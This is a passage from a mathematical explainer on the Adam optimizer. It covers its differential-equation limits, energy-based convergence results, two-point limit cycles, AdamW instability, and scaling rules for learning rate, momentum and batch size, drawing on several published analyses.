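There is also an intermediate scaling, in which β₁ and β₂ approach 1 but more slowly than s approaches 0. Dereich, Jentzen and Kassing note that earlier work on algorithms with two time scales typically assumes this. The memory then covers ever more steps, so the noise averages out, but it spans ever less time, so m and v keep up with the current θ:

| As s → 0 | Steps in memory | Time in memory | Limiting equation |
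|---|---|---|---|
| β fixed | Constant | Shrinks to zero | θ′ = A(θ) |
| 1 − β → 0, more slowly than s | Grows | Shrinks to zero | θ′ = −∇f/(√((∇f)² + σ²) + ε) |
| 1 − β proportional to s | Grows | Constant | Adam equation, with σ² added to the target of v |

In the intermediate and finite-memory limits, θ can rest only where ∇f = 0. Only the fixed-β limit has Adam's bias towards other points.

### Which limit describes default Adam?

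A real run uses a single value of s and of each β, so neither limit describes it exactly, but a limit is still a good approximation if its assumptions nearly hold. The fixed-β limit requires the gradient to change little over the distance the parameters travel within the memory of m and v. At the default settings, a parameter moving at full speed travels about 0.01 within m's memory and 1 within v's.

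For the loss θ²/2, starting from θ = 1 with exact gradients, the gradient changes by only 1% over the first ten steps, but sign flow would bring it to zero within a thousand steps. Solving the finite-memory equation numerically gives θ ≈ 0.26 at t = 1, when sign flow has reached 0. By then m is within about 2% of the current gradient, but √v is 0.57, more than twice the gradient, because v still includes the larger earlier gradients. Default Adam is therefore close to the fixed-β limit in m but not in v. The RMSProp equation, which has no m but keeps v as a variable, is a good approximation here.

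*Task-Contribution Dynamics of Adam in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* uses the same separation. It treats the ratio (1 − β₂)/(1 − β₁), which is 0.01 at the default settings, as a small parameter. The analysis covers only the smooth early phase of training. In the paper's test on a Poisson problem, that phase ended in intermittent spikes and then persistent oscillations.

For a network, the equation may need to include m as well as v. In a direction where the curvature divided by √v is P, the gradient changes substantially over a time of about 1/P. The memory of m is much shorter than this only if P is well below 100, and the memory of v only if P is well below 1. At the default settings, Adam on a quadratic remains stable until P reaches 38,000, so a network can have many directions in which both averages lag behind the gradient. The finite-memory equation is the safer choice for default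 Adam because it can describe both slow and fast changes in the gradient. But where P is largest, the gradient changes within a few steps, and no small-step limit is reliable.

Gradient noise reduces how far the parameters move. If the noise has a standard deviation ten times the mean gradient, a parameter drifts by only about 0.1 in 1,000 steps, with a random scatter of about 0.03, so the gradient changes less within v's memory. Because v also averages over many batches when β₂ = 0.999, the intermediate equation is then a reasonable approximation, and the bias of the Adam vector field is a small correction.

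Large language model training often uses settings closer to the fixed-β limit. Dereich, Do and colleagues list β₂ = 0.95 for GPT-3, with a learning rate that falls from 6 × 10⁻⁵ to 6 × 10⁻⁶. With this β₂, v averages over about the last 20 steps. In 20 steps, a parameter that moves by the full learning rate each time travels 0.0012 at the peak rate and 0.00012 at the final rate.

Even if the parameters move only a short distance, v can lag behind the squared gradient when the gradient shrinks quickly. *Watch Your Step* (2026) finds that the outcome for classifiers trained with Adam depends on the learning-rate schedule. When training is slow enough, m and v follow the current gradient and its square, and Adam approaches sign descent. When training is fast, the gradients shrink faster than the old squared gradients decay in v. The relative sizes of v's coordinates then stop changing, and Adam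 behaves like momentum gradient descent with a fixed rescaling of each parameter.

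## Long-run behaviour: Adam's equation converges while Adam can cycle

The limit theorems for Adam compare its steps with a curve only over a fixed time interval, so they don't determine where either ends up if training continues indefinitely. For the Adam equation, an energy argument shows that the motion dies out under mild conditions. But Adam itself can jump back and forth across a minimum forever, even on a one-parameter quadratic with exact gradients.

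### An energy that never rises

As with the heavy ball equation, the loss can rise along a solution of the Adam equation. Belotto da Silva and Gazeau therefore add a kinetic term to the loss:

E = f(θ) + (1/2h) ‖m/(v + ε)^(1/4)‖².

The squared norm N is the sum of mᵢ²/√(vᵢ + ε) over the coordinates. For the heavy ball method, h and the denominator are both 1, so E is the mechanical energy of the ball.

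Four things change E over time. The motion of θ changes the loss at the rate −Σ mᵢ∂ᵢf/√(vᵢ + ε), but the gradient term in m′ = h∇f − rm adds exactly the same amount back to the kinetic term, so these two cancel. The decay term −rm removes energy at the rate (r/h)N. A change in h contributes −(h′/2h²)N. Finally, a falling v makes N larger. Since v can fall at a relative rate of at most q, 1/√(v + ε) can grow at a relative rate of at most q/2, which adds at most (q/4h)N. Altogether,

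dE/dt ≤ −(1/2h) [2r − q/2 + h′/h] N.

The energy never rises as long as the bracket is not negative. For Adam, h and r both equal c₁, and q equals c₂. Late in training these tend to (1 − β₁)/s and (1 − β₂)/s, and h′ vanishes. The bracket is then positive if 4(1 − β₁) > 1 − β₂, or

3 + β₂ > 4β₁.

The default settings satisfy the condition easily, since 3 + β₂ is 3.999 and 4β₁ is 3.6. The pair β₁ = 0.99 and β₂ = 0.95 narrowly fails, with 3.95 against 3.96. In terms of time constants, α₁ must be less than about 4α₂, which Barakat and Bianchi also needed for their limit theorem. Under this condition, the decay of m removes energy faster than a shrinking denominator can add it.

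The Adam equation may still converge for a pair that fails the condition. Close to a minimum with exact gradients, v is negligible compared with ε, and the equation reduces to a heavy ball equation with friction 1/α₁, which settles down for any value of α₂. Belotto da Silva and Gazeau give an example without v that does fail to converge to a minimum. With h = 1/t and r = 1/(4t), the bracket is always negative, the energy keeps rising, and the solution cannot settle there.

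The energy also falls at the start of training. For small t, Adam's h, r and q are all close to 1/t and h′/h is close to −1/t, so the bracket is about 1/(2t). Since 1/h is zero at t = 0, the energy initially equals the loss. Therefore, f(θ(t)) never exceeds f(θ₀). Barakat and Bianchi attribute this guarantee to bias correction. The discrete algorithm doesn't have it. On θ²/2 with s = 0.001, a run that starts at θ = 0.0001 moves to about −0.0009 after one step, where the loss is 81 times as large.

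### Where the curve ends up

Belotto da Silva and Gazeau use the energy to study the long-run behaviour of the Adam equation. They assume that ε is positive, that the loss has continuous second derivatives, that 3 + β₂ > 4β₁ and that the solution stays bounded. The last assumption holds if the loss goes to infinity in every direction, because the energy bounds the loss from above.

Under these assumptions, m and v go to zero and the loss tends to a critical value, meaning the value of f at some point where the gradient is zero. The loss need not be convex. The theorem does not imply that θ converges, since θ could drift forever among critical points with the same loss.

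Barakat and Bianchi rule out such drifting for noisy gradients by also assuming the Łojasiewicz inequality. Near each critical point θ*, the gradient's length must be at least a constant times |f(θ) − f(θ*)|^(1−κ), for some κ between 0 and ½. All analytic functions satisfy this. They also assume that the loss goes to infinity in every direction, that the critical values contain no interval, and that the mean squared gradient is positive everywhere. Under these assumptions, θ converges to a single critical point. Convergence is exponential if κ = ½, as at the minimum of a quadratic, and otherwise at least as fast as t^(−κ/(1−2κ)). For the loss θ⁴, κ is ¼ and the guaranteed rate is 1/√t.

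A critical point may be a saddle instead of a minimum. Belotto da Silva and Gazeau show that solutions typically avoid saddles if every critical point is either a local minimum or an isolated point where the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue. For any starting time t₀ > 0, the initial triples (θ, m, v) from which the solution approaches a critical point of the second kind form a set of measure zero.

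In Adam, however, m and v start at the gradient and its square rather than at random values. With d parameters, the states that Adam's equation can reach at t₀ therefore form a d-dimensional surface in a 3d-dimensional space. This surface also has measure zero, so the theorem as stated does not rule out that many of Adam's own starting points lead to saddles.

For convex losses with a minimum, they also bound the speed of convergence. The gap f − f* falls at the rate 1/t, but only until it reaches a level of

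K ln(1/β₁)(1 − β₂)/(s(1 − β₁)),

where K depends on the loss and the starting values. At the default settings this is 1.05K, and with β₂ = 0.99 it is 10.5K. Belotto da Silva and Gazeau see this as a justification for choosing β₂ close to 1. It is weak support, because the formula is only an upper bound and K is unknown.

The loss still falls below this level and converges to its minimum, but the theorem gives no rate for that part of the descent. The level comes from the part of the proof that allows for changes in v, which adds the integral of q, divided by roughly t, to the bound. For Adam, q tends to a constant, so the ratio does too. For AdaFom, q is 1/t, and the bound goes to zero as ln(t)/t. The RMSProp equation has the same v as Adam but no momentum, and Belotto da Silva and Gazeau prove a 1/t rate for it all the way to the minimum. The leftover level may therefore reflect the method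 of proof more than the behaviour of the Adam equation.

### A cycle between two points

The jumping that Ma and colleagues saw in RMSProp on the loss θ²/2 is an exact cycle, and Adam with β₁ = 0 has it too. Ignore ε and suppose that θ = s/2 and v = s²/4. The gradient is s/2 and so is √v, so the next position is

s/2 − s · (s/2)/(s/2) = −s/2.

The squared gradient there is again s²/4, which leaves v unchanged for any β₂. The next step returns θ to s/2, so θ alternates between the two points forever. Belotto da Silva and Gazeau use this example to show that Adam need not converge even without noise.

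The cycle attracts nearby starting points. If the jumps become smaller, the gradients shrink, v falls and the effective step s/√v grows, which enlarges the jumps again, while larger jumps raise v and so shorten the next ones. Linearising around the cycle shows that it is attracting for every β₂ between 0 and 1. At β₂ = 0.5, deviations from the cycle shrink by about 30% per step.

The cycle is also exactly at a stability threshold. The preconditioned sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of DH, where H is the Hessian and D = diag(1/(√v̂ + ε)) contains the reciprocals of Adam's denominators. *Beyond Quadratic Loss* (2026) states that Adam's stability threshold for this quantity is 2(1 + β₁)/((1 − β₁)s) in any locally quadratic region of a network's loss, with D held fixed. With β₁ = 0, the threshold is 2/s, as for gradient descent. On the cycle, the curvature is 1 and √v is s/2, so the preconditioned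 sharpness is exactly 2/s. A loss with a different curvature λ has the same cycle, because the gradient and √v are both multiplied by λ. A positive ε moves the two points to ±(s/2 − ε) but leaves the preconditioned sharpness at 2/s, and the cycle disappears only if s is at most 2ε.

Belotto da Silva and Gazeau illustrate the cycle with a simulation on the loss x² + y², using learning rate s = 0.01, β₂ = 0.5 and ε = 10⁻⁸. The iterates end up alternating between (0.005, 0.005) and (−0.005, −0.005), and the loss stops falling after about 50 steps, at 0.00005. This final loss is proportional to s², so a smaller learning rate reduces it but cannot bring it to zero.

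The loss that remains on the cycle is small for one parameter but adds up over many. In one dimension with curvature 1, it is s²/8, or 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ at s = 0.001. If a million such parameters cycled independently, their combined loss would be 0.125.

### Why the cycle contradicts no theorem

With β₁ = 0, the matching differential equation is the RMSProp equation, whose solution on θ²/2 goes to zero, while Adam's iterates stay s/2 away from zero. The finite-time error bound allows this gap because it only limits the difference between the iterates and the solution to a multiple of s.

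The two results take limits in a different order. In the approximation theorem, the time is fixed and the steps converge to the curve as s goes to zero. In a training run, s is fixed and the distance from the minimum tends to s/2 as the number of steps grows. So the convergence of the curve as t grows does not imply that the steps converge at a fixed s.

The positions on the cycle are close to the end of the curve, but the parameter moves a distance of s in each time interval of length s, so its speed is 1 while the curve has almost stopped. The energy argument also fails, because the steps alternate between the same two states and so cannot keep lowering any energy.

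### Cycles with momentum

Bock and Weiß (2022), in *Non-Convergence and Limit Cycles in the Adam optimizer*, extended the two-point cycle to all values of β₁ and β₂ between 0 and 1, on the loss λθ²/2. Their proof relied on computer algebra, but with ε = 0 the cycle itself is easy to check by hand. If θ alternates between x and −x, the gradient alternates between λx and −λx. The average m must then alternate too, and m = −β₁m + (1 − β₁)λx gives m = λx(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁). Since √v = λx, each step has length s(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁). This has to equal 2x, so

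x = s(1 − β₁)/(2(1 + β₁)).

At the default settings, x is 0.000026, much smaller than the 0.0005 without momentum. The preconditioned sharpness, λ/√v = 1/x, again exactly equals the stability threshold, which is 38,000 here.

Bias correction does not prevent the cycle, because its effect decays exponentially. Bock and Weiß found that whether the cycle attracts nearby runs depends only on β₁ and β₂. This is because, without ε, measuring θ in units of s removes both s and λ from the update. They also give numerical evidence that the cycle is stable when β₁ and β₂ are near 0 and unstable when they are near 1, as they are by default.

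Adam can fail to converge even when the two-point cycle is unstable. In one experiment with the default settings and a curvature of 10, Bock and Weiß started Adam almost exactly on the two-point cycle. Adam left that cycle and ended in one with a longer period, repeatedly approaching the minimum and moving away. In another experiment, with s = 0.5, β₁ = 0.2 and β₂ = 0.5, they started Adam about 10⁻¹⁶ from the minimum, and it moved out to a stable cycle at ±0.167, as the formula predicts.

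The size of ε determines whether the minimum can attract Adam's steps. Bock and Weiß put ε inside the square root, so the denominator at the minimum is √ε. For λ = 1 and the default β₁ and ε, the minimum is then stable for learning rates up to 0.0038, which includes the default of 0.001. With Adam's original denominator √v + ε, the limit is 3.8 × 10⁻⁷. Bock and Weiß call the numerical difference between the two forms marginal, but on this loss it determines whether Adam can settle at the minimum with its default settings.

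*Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) analyses oscillation with momentum by writing θ and m as a linear system whose matrix changes with v at every step. A product of different matrices can grow even if each is stable on its own, but v falls by at most a factor of β₂ per step, which limits how quickly the matrices can change. The paper uses this limit to prove that the oscillation contracts while the preconditioned sharpness is below a cutoff, and that Adam passes the cutoff after finitely many steps. The proof requires β₂ > β₁², and the paper shows that this condition cannot be dropped.

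Adam does not cycle at every minimum. Bai, Zhao and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Adam Convergence on Highly Degenerate Polynomials*, identify a class of very flat polynomials on which it converges with no learning-rate schedule. The loss θ⁴/4, whose curvature 3θ² vanishes at the minimum, shows how this can happen when β₁ = 0. Near the minimum the new gradients are so small that v shrinks by a factor of β₂ per step, and θ eventually shrinks by a factor of β₂^(1/4) per step. Then θ² and √v shrink at the same rate, and as long as √v is well above ε, the preconditioned sharpness stays at 3(1 − β₂^(1/4))/s. For β₂ = 0.999 that is 0.00075/s, far below the threshold of 2/s. On a quadratic the curvature stays constant while √v falls, so the preconditioned sharpness rises until it reaches the threshold.

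### Constant and decaying learning rates

Gradient noise is a second reason Adam may not converge at a constant learning rate. *Non-convergence of Adam and other adaptive stochastic gradient descent optimization methods* (Dereich, Graeber and Jentzen, 2026) considers the loss E‖θ − X‖², where X is random, bounded and not constant. If s²/J does not tend to zero, where J is the batch size, Adam does not converge in mean square to any point, fixed or random. This holds for all β₁ and β₂ in [0, 1).

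They prove the same for deep networks with bounded data, squared loss and continuously differentiable activations whose derivatives grow at most polynomially, provided that the expected loss stays above some positive constant for every choice of parameters. Like Adam, plain stochastic gradient descent keeps moving at a constant learning rate, because each new batch gives it another random push.

A weaker form of convergence still holds for Adam. Barakat and Bianchi keep s constant during each run, let the run continue indefinitely, and compare runs with smaller and smaller s. If the time constants of m and v stay fixed and the iterates remain bounded in probability, the expected fraction of steps that Adam spends more than any given distance from the critical points goes to zero as s does. Unlike the finite-time approximation theorem, this result describes the long-run behaviour of the discrete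 algorithm. Adam can still keep jumping around near a minimum.

The jumps die out only if the learning rate decreases during the run. On the quadratic, the size of the cycle is proportional to the learning rate s. For noisy gradients, Barakat and Bianchi prove that a modified Adam converges to the set of critical points with probability one. For this result, the learning rates sₖ must have an infinite sum, so that the parameters can travel any distance, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that the total noise stays limited. The choice sₖ = 1/k meets both conditions, but the squares of 1/√k have an infinite sum. The ratio of successive learning rates must also tend to 1.

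Their theorem also requires 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂ to shrink in proportion to the learning rate, with 1 − β₂ less than four times 1 − β₁ in the limit, which is the energy condition again. The bias correction must also change, because it now involves the product of all the β values so far. Besides their earlier conditions on the loss, they assume independent samples, bounded fourth moments of the gradient on every bounded region, and iterates that stay bounded. If there are finitely or countably many critical points, the iterates converge to one of them.

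Decreasing the learning rate alone is not always enough to make Adam converge to the best point. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (2026) constructs an online problem in which a new linear loss arrives at every step and θ must stay between −4 and −2. The learning rate goes to zero, but its sum is infinite. For any fixed β₁ and β₂, there is a sequence of losses on which Adam converges to −2, although the best fixed θ is −4. As with the Adam vector field, the average of m/√v differs from the average gradient, and here the two point in opposite directions. The construction also works for AdamW. The losses depend on β₁ and β₂, so the result does not show that any particular setting fails on ordinary training problems.

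### AdamW: an equation that may never settle

With weight decay w, the AdamW equation late in training is

θ′ = −m/(√v + ε) − wθ,

with the usual equations for m and v. A resting point now has to balance the loss against the pull of weight decay, so in each coordinate ∂ᵢf = −w(√vᵢ + ε)θᵢ. In general, the gradient does not vanish there.

With exact gradients, v at rest is the squared gradient, and solving for the gradient's size gives

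|∂ᵢf| = εw|θᵢ|/(1 − w|θᵢ|).

This requires w|θᵢ| < 1. The resting points are therefore the stationary points of a different loss,

f(θ) + ε Σ [−ln(1 − w|θᵢ|)/w − |θᵢ|],

whose added term rises to infinity as any parameter approaches 1/w in size. One might expect the AdamW equation to converge to the minima of this implicit objective. But Wang and Ning report that Su, Chen and Liu (2026), in *A Stability Analysis of AdamW*, proved that even a strict local minimum of the implicit objective can be an unstable resting point. They also displayed solutions that oscillate without converging.

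For a single parameter, one can derive the stability condition by linearising the equation around the resting point. Write a = 1/α₁, b = 1/α₂ and ρ = w|θ|, and let P be the preconditioned sharpness. If the curvature is positive, the resting point is stable when

(w + a + b)(w(a + b) + ab + P(a − ρb)) > ab(w + P(1 − ρ)).

If a = 1 and b = 3, m averages over three times as long a period as v. With w = 0.1 and a resting point at θ = 5, the inequality fails once P exceeds about 3.8. The denominator at rest is only 2ε, so with ε = 10⁻⁸ a curvature of 8 × 10⁻⁸ is enough to make the inequality fail. Yet the energy condition that makes Adam's equation converge still holds, because b is less than 4a. The inequality always holds if b is at most a, as it is at the default settings, so this one-parameter instability can occur only when v averages over a shorter period than m.

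Su, Chen and Liu also proposed a modified optimiser, AdamMe, which rescales the weight-decay term but keeps the same resting points. Wang and Ning report that Su, Chen and Liu proved a convergence theorem for AdamMe's differential equation. If b ≤ 4a, every bounded solution that starts in a suitable region approaches the set of resting points. If the resting points that such a solution can approach are isolated, it converges to one of them. The theorem does not prove that solutions are bounded.

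Wang and Ning study AdamW itself, with gradient noise, bias correction and a small fixed w. They again require b ≤ 4a. The loss f must go to infinity in every direction and be twice continuously differentiable near its critical points, and the mean squared gradient must be positive everywhere and vary smoothly enough. They prove that θ, m and v converge to a single resting point if the critical points are isolated and the Hessian at each has at most one flat direction (an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero).

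The number of flat directions matters because the solution approaches a surface whose dimension equals that number. Near an isolated critical point with one flat direction, this surface is a curve segment, so the solution cannot loop along it as it could on a two-dimensional surface. Large neural networks often have connected families of minima, which the convergence theorem does not cover.

The resting point lies close to a critical point of f when w is small, but the distance depends on how flat the loss is. For one family of polynomials of degree p with a minimum at 1, Wang and Ning find a distance of about (2w)^(1/(p−1)). With w = 0.0001, this is 0.06 for p = 4 and 0.18 for p = 6.

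They then construct a loss with two flat directions on which AdamW never settles. It has three parameters, is strictly convex and has its only minimum at (1, 1, 1). With ζ for the displacement from the minimum along the diagonal and y for the displacement perpendicular to it, the loss is

¼‖y‖⁴ + ½ζ².

The Hessian at the minimum is zero in the whole plane of y. Wang and Ning choose gradient noise whose variance depends on position, so the denominators of the three coordinates change differently as θ moves within this plane. With a = b = 1 and ε at most 1, they prove that the solution from one fixed starting point stays bounded but does not converge, however small the positive weight decay. In their simulations, the solution traces nearly closed loops around the resting point.

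An expansion for small w explains the loops. In the plane, the varying denominators turn the steady pull of weight decay into an outward push of (2.5 − ε)wy and a sideways push of size 1.5w‖y‖. The loss pushes inward with force ‖y‖³, which is too weak near the centre to stop the outward motion. The outward push and the loss's force balance at a radius of √((2.5 − ε)w), where the sideways push keeps θ circling. For w = 0.0001 and a small ε, the radius is about 0.016 and one loop takes about 84,000 units of time, or 84 million steps at a learning rate of 0.001.

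## Changing the learning rate or batch size: what happens to Adam's memory

If the step size s changes, Adam keeps to the same curve only if the time constants α₁ and α₂ stay fixed. Since β = exp(−s/α), multiplying s by c turns β into β^c. From the default settings, the rule gives:

| | Default | Tenfold rise | Tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| β₁ | 0.9 | 0.349 | 0.9895 |
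| β₂ | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.9999 |
| Time constant of m, in steps | 9.5 | 0.95 | 95 |
| Time constant of v, in steps | 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 |

The simpler formula 1 − c(1 − β) gives nearly the same value when c(1 − β) is small. But for β₁ = 0.9, it reaches zero at c = 10 and is negative for larger c.

The rule keeps the differential equation the same, but it doesn't ensure that the steps stay close to the solution. After a tenfold rise in the learning rate, one step is longer than the time constant of m, so the approximation of m is crude. The larger steps are also less stable. On a quadratic loss, the stability threshold for the preconditioned sharpness drops from 38,000 to 3,800 if β₁ stays at 0.9, and to about 410 if β₁ falls to 0.349.

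Belotto da Silva and Gazeau tested the rule with three runs. The reference run used s = 0.001 and β₂ = 0.99, which gives α₂ ≈ 0.0995. The second run raised s to 0.01 and kept β₂ at 0.99, while the third raised s to 0.01 and lowered β₂ to 0.904. The third run stayed much closer to the reference than the second did. This is because, over 0.1 units of time, the weight that v gives to an old squared gradient falls to 37% of its earlier value in the first and third runs, but only to 90% in the second.

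The test covers a single change of step size and adjusts only β₂. It measures the distance between trajectories, so it can't show that the rule improves training.

### Learning-rate schedules

Common schedules lower the learning rate s during training but keep β₁ and β₂ constant, which moves Adam towards the fixed-β limit. Belotto da Silva and Gazeau advise adjusting β along with s to preserve the dynamics. GPT-3's schedule lowers the learning rate tenfold, so β₂ would have to rise from 0.95 to 0.995.

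When the learning rate sₖ varies, the rule sets β = exp(−sₖ/α) at each step. The product of the β values so far is then exp(−t/α), where t is the sum of the learning rates so far, so the bias correction keeps the same form as in the differential equation.

This advice makes sense only if the original curve is worth keeping. The equation doesn't determine which pair of time constants is best, and a schedule with fixed β may work better on a given problem.

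### Stochastic differential equations

So far the batch size has stayed the same. A larger batch makes the gradient less noisy, which also changes v and therefore the size of Adam's steps. To follow both effects, we need an equation that includes the noise.

A stochastic differential equation (SDE) adds random pushes to the velocity:

dθ = F(θ) dt + G(θ) dW.

Here W is Brownian motion. Its change over a time h is Gaussian with mean zero and variance h, and is independent of all earlier changes. The counterpart of an Euler step is

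θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + hF(θₖ) + √h G(θₖ)zₖ,

where zₖ is a standard Gaussian random number.

Plain stochastic gradient descent has this form. If the batch gradient has noise of standard deviation σ, one step changes θ by −s∇f − sσz. Taking h = s gives

dθ = −∇f dt + √s σ dW,

where the sign in front of dW makes no difference because the noise is symmetric. Since σ² is proportional to 1/B for a batch of B examples, the random term depends only on s/B. Multiplying the batch size and the learning rate by the same factor leaves the equation unchanged. This is the linear scaling rule, which practitioners had found by experiment before the SDE explained it.

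The solution of an SDE is random, so it need not match a particular training run. The usual guarantee is weak approximation, which means approximation in distribution. For a smooth test function φ of the optimiser's state, such as the squared length of θ, the mean of φ over many runs differs from its mean over many solutions by at most a constant times the time step, at every step up to a fixed final time. The constant depends on φ.

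### The square-root rule

Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, derive such equations for RMSProp and Adam. They begin with a linear loss, whose mean gradient is a constant b. Suppose that the noise σ is much larger than b and that β₂ is close to 1. Then √v is close to σ, and one step of RMSProp changes θ by about

−s(b + σz)/σ = −sb/σ − sz.

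The random part of each step has size s, the learning rate, whatever the noise level σ, because dividing by Adam's denominator cancels σ. After k steps, the average displacement is −ksb/σ and the random scatter is s√k. If the noise level changes, both stay the same only if ks² and sσ stay the same. This is why Malladi and colleagues measure time as t = ks² instead of ks. Since σ is proportional to 1/√B, where B is the batch size, the learning rate must grow as √B and the number of steps must fall as 1/B.

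For example, if σ is ten times b, θ drifts by 10s and scatters by 10s in 100 steps. With a batch four times as large, σ is five times b. If the learning rate also doubles to 2s, 25 steps use the same number of examples and again produce a drift of 10s and a scatter of 10s.

For Adam, multiplying the batch size by κ requires

s → √κ s

1 − β → κ(1 − β), for both β₁ and β₂

ε → ε/√κ.

The second line keeps the length of Adam's memory fixed when time is measured as ks². For β close to 1, it is nearly the same as β → β^κ, which again avoids negative values. Since each step now uses κ times as many examples, m and v average over the same amount of data as before. The third line keeps ε in proportion to √v.

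For a general loss, write the noise covariance as σ²Σ(θ), and let u = v/σ², σ₀ = sσ and aᵢ = (1 − βᵢ)/s². Leaving out ε and the bias correction, the Adam SDE is

dθ = −m/(σ₀√u) dt

dm = a₁(∇f(θ) − m) dt + a₁σ₀Σ(θ)^(1/2) dW

du = a₂(diag Σ(θ) − u) dt.

The squared mean gradient no longer appears in the equation for v because the noise variance is much larger. In this regime, Adam rescales each parameter's update according to the noise in its gradient, and hardly at all according to the size of its mean gradient.

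Malladi and colleagues prove that the weak error is at most a constant times s². When two runs use batch sizes that differ by a factor of κ, their results differ by at most a constant times (1 + κ)s². The proof requires a smooth loss and noise that is neither heavy-tailed nor very skewed. It also requires σ to grow as 1/s, so that noise keeps dominating as s shrinks. They also show that no SDE approximation exists if the noise is much smaller than the gradient.

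### Tests of the square-root rule

On CIFAR-10, Malladi and colleagues trained two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, with batch sizes from 256 to 8,192. Under the square-root rule, the gap in performance between the smallest and largest batches was at most 3%. They also ran larger experiments, including ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the language model RoBERTa-large and a 12-layer GPT. In these, the gap was at most 1.5% in test accuracy for vision and 0.5 in perplexity for language.

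Similar final accuracy is only indirect evidence for the SDE, since different trajectories can end at the same accuracy. A second experiment tested the approximation more directly. To approach the SDE, one would like to shrink s along the scaling rule, but the batch size cannot go below 1. Malladi and colleagues instead combined two independent batch gradients as r₁g₁ + r₂g₂, with

r₁ = ½(1 − √(2ℓ² − 1)) and r₂ = ½(1 + √(2ℓ² − 1)).

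The weights add up to 1, so the mean gradient stays the same. The squares of the weights add up to ℓ², so the noise grows by a factor of ℓ. The researchers then divided s by ℓ and 1 − β by ℓ², multiplied ε by ℓ, and took ℓ² small steps in place of each original step. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, runs with ℓ up to 8 stayed close to ordinary Adam in gradient norm, noise level and accuracy. This is good evidence that the SDE describes Adam at a practical step size on this problem, at least for these averaged quantities.

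### The start of training and noise in v

Bias correction causes trouble at t = 0 in the SDE too. It multiplies the velocity by

√(1 − exp(−a₂t)) / (1 − exp(−a₁t)),

which grows like 1/√t as t goes to zero. Malladi and colleagues therefore start the comparison at some t₀ > 0. Their result on batch sizes assumes that the runs already agree in distribution at that point, although they report that the rule works in practice without this condition.

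Callisti, Romito and Triggiano (2025), in *Effective Continuous Equations for Adaptive SGD*, avoid the infinite velocity by evaluating the correction for m one step later, as the algorithm does. The denominator then starts near 1 − β₁ instead of 0, and their theorem covers the run from its first step. But the slope of √v is still infinite at v = 0, so they replace the square root near zero with a smooth function. This leaves the discrete algorithm unchanged only if v starts above zero, but standard Adam starts it at zero.

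They also derive more accurate equations, with a weak error proportional to the square of the time step. In these equations, v has a second source of randomness, independent of the first. It arises because the squared noise fluctuates around its mean, and for symmetric noise these fluctuations are uncorrelated with the noise itself. For Gaussian noise with constant variance, v fluctuates by about 3% at β₂ = 0.999 and about 23% at β₂ = 0.95. The simpler SDE ignores these fluctuations, which is harder to justify at β₂ = 0.95, a common setting for language models.

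The more accurate equations do not guarantee that v stays positive, so they too need the smoothed square root. Callisti and colleagues' numerical tests used RMSProp on a six-parameter problem with synthetic data and a quadratic loss, so they provide no direct evidence about Adam on neural networks.

### Where the noiseless and noisy rules disagree

The noiseless rule multiplies s by c and raises β to the power c. The noisy rule also multiplies s by c, but it multiplies the batch size by c² and raises β to the power c². If s doubles, a β₁ of 0.9 becomes 0.81 under the noiseless rule and 0.656 under the noisy rule.

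Callisti and colleagues show that the two rules are the ends of one family, indexed by p from 0 to 1. In this family, 1 − β shrinks as s^(1+p), the batch size shrinks as s^(2p), and each step lasts s^(1+p). At p = 0, the batch size is fixed, the time after k steps is ks, and the limit is the Adam equation with the noise variance added to the target of v. At p = 1, the limit is the SDE of Malladi and colleagues. The exponents imply that, in the limit, the motion stays random only at p = 1 and the squared gradient remains in v only at p = 0.

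If the learning rate changes but the batch size doesn't, the rule to use is β^c, which preserves the average path, though the random scatter around it grows as √c. No choice of β can preserve both the average path and the scatter, because the noisy rule requires sσ to stay constant.

If the batch size is multiplied by κ and the total amount of data is fixed, both views replace β with β^κ, but they scale the learning rate differently. Without noise, k steps at learning rate s cover a time ks, so covering the same time in κ times fewer steps requires a learning rate κ times as large. When noise dominates, the learning rate is multiplied by √κ instead.

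The transition between the two is gradual. For one parameter, let r be the ratio of the mean gradient to the noise. When v has a long memory, Adam's average step is about s · r/√(1 + r²), where s is the learning rate. Making the batch four times as large doubles r and cuts the number of steps to a quarter. To cover the same distance, the learning rate has to rise by a factor of 2.03 if r was 0.1 and 3.99 if r was 10.

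| Change | Learning rate | β | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate × c, same batch | cs | β^c | Average path |
| Batch × κ, mostly noise | √κ s | β^κ | Distribution of runs, for the same data |
| Batch × κ, little noise | κs | β^κ | Path, for the same data |

*A Stochastic-Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking* (Luo, Gagné and colleagues, 2026) applies an Adam SDE for small steps and large batches to grokking, in which a network generalises only long after it has fitted its training data. In this SDE, time is ks and the random term is proportional to √(s/B), so it fits the last row of the table.

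Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, found the same transition on a quadratic loss with noisy gradients. They tuned the learning rate of sign descent with momentum separately at each batch size B. As the curvature increased relative to the noise, the scaling of the best learning rate changed from roughly √B to roughly B. A network has some directions where curvature is high relative to the noise and others where it is low, so no single learning rate can follow the right scaling rule in all of them.

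They then looked for this effect in a language model trained mainly with Muon, an optimiser that orthogonalises the momentum of each weight matrix. Partway through training, they increased the batch size 16-fold and the learning rate 4-fold. For switches between steps 1,000 and 9,000, keeping small-batch updates in only the 768 sharpest of about 85 million directions removed 35–59.5% of the resulting loss gap over the next 1,024 small-batch steps. Using a random set of 768 directions instead changed the gap by at most 3%. The effect disappeared for switches near the end of training.

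### Memory measured in tokens

The rule β → β^κ keeps the length of Adam's memory fixed when measured in tokens, the word fragments a language model trains on. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (Marek, Lotfi et al., 2025) tested this for β₂. It defines the half-life of β₂ as the number of tokens after which the weight on an old squared gradient has halved. At β₂ = 0.95 and a batch of 512 sequences, the half-life is 13.5 steps, or about 6,900 sequences. Keeping the same half-life with one sequence per batch requires β₂ = 0.9999.

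In their main experiment, they trained a 30-million-parameter model on 600 million tokens, with batches from 1 to 4,096 sequences. At each batch size they searched jointly over the learning rate, β₁ and β₂. Keeping the half-life of v fixed worked well at every batch size, while keeping β₂ fixed did poorly with small batches.

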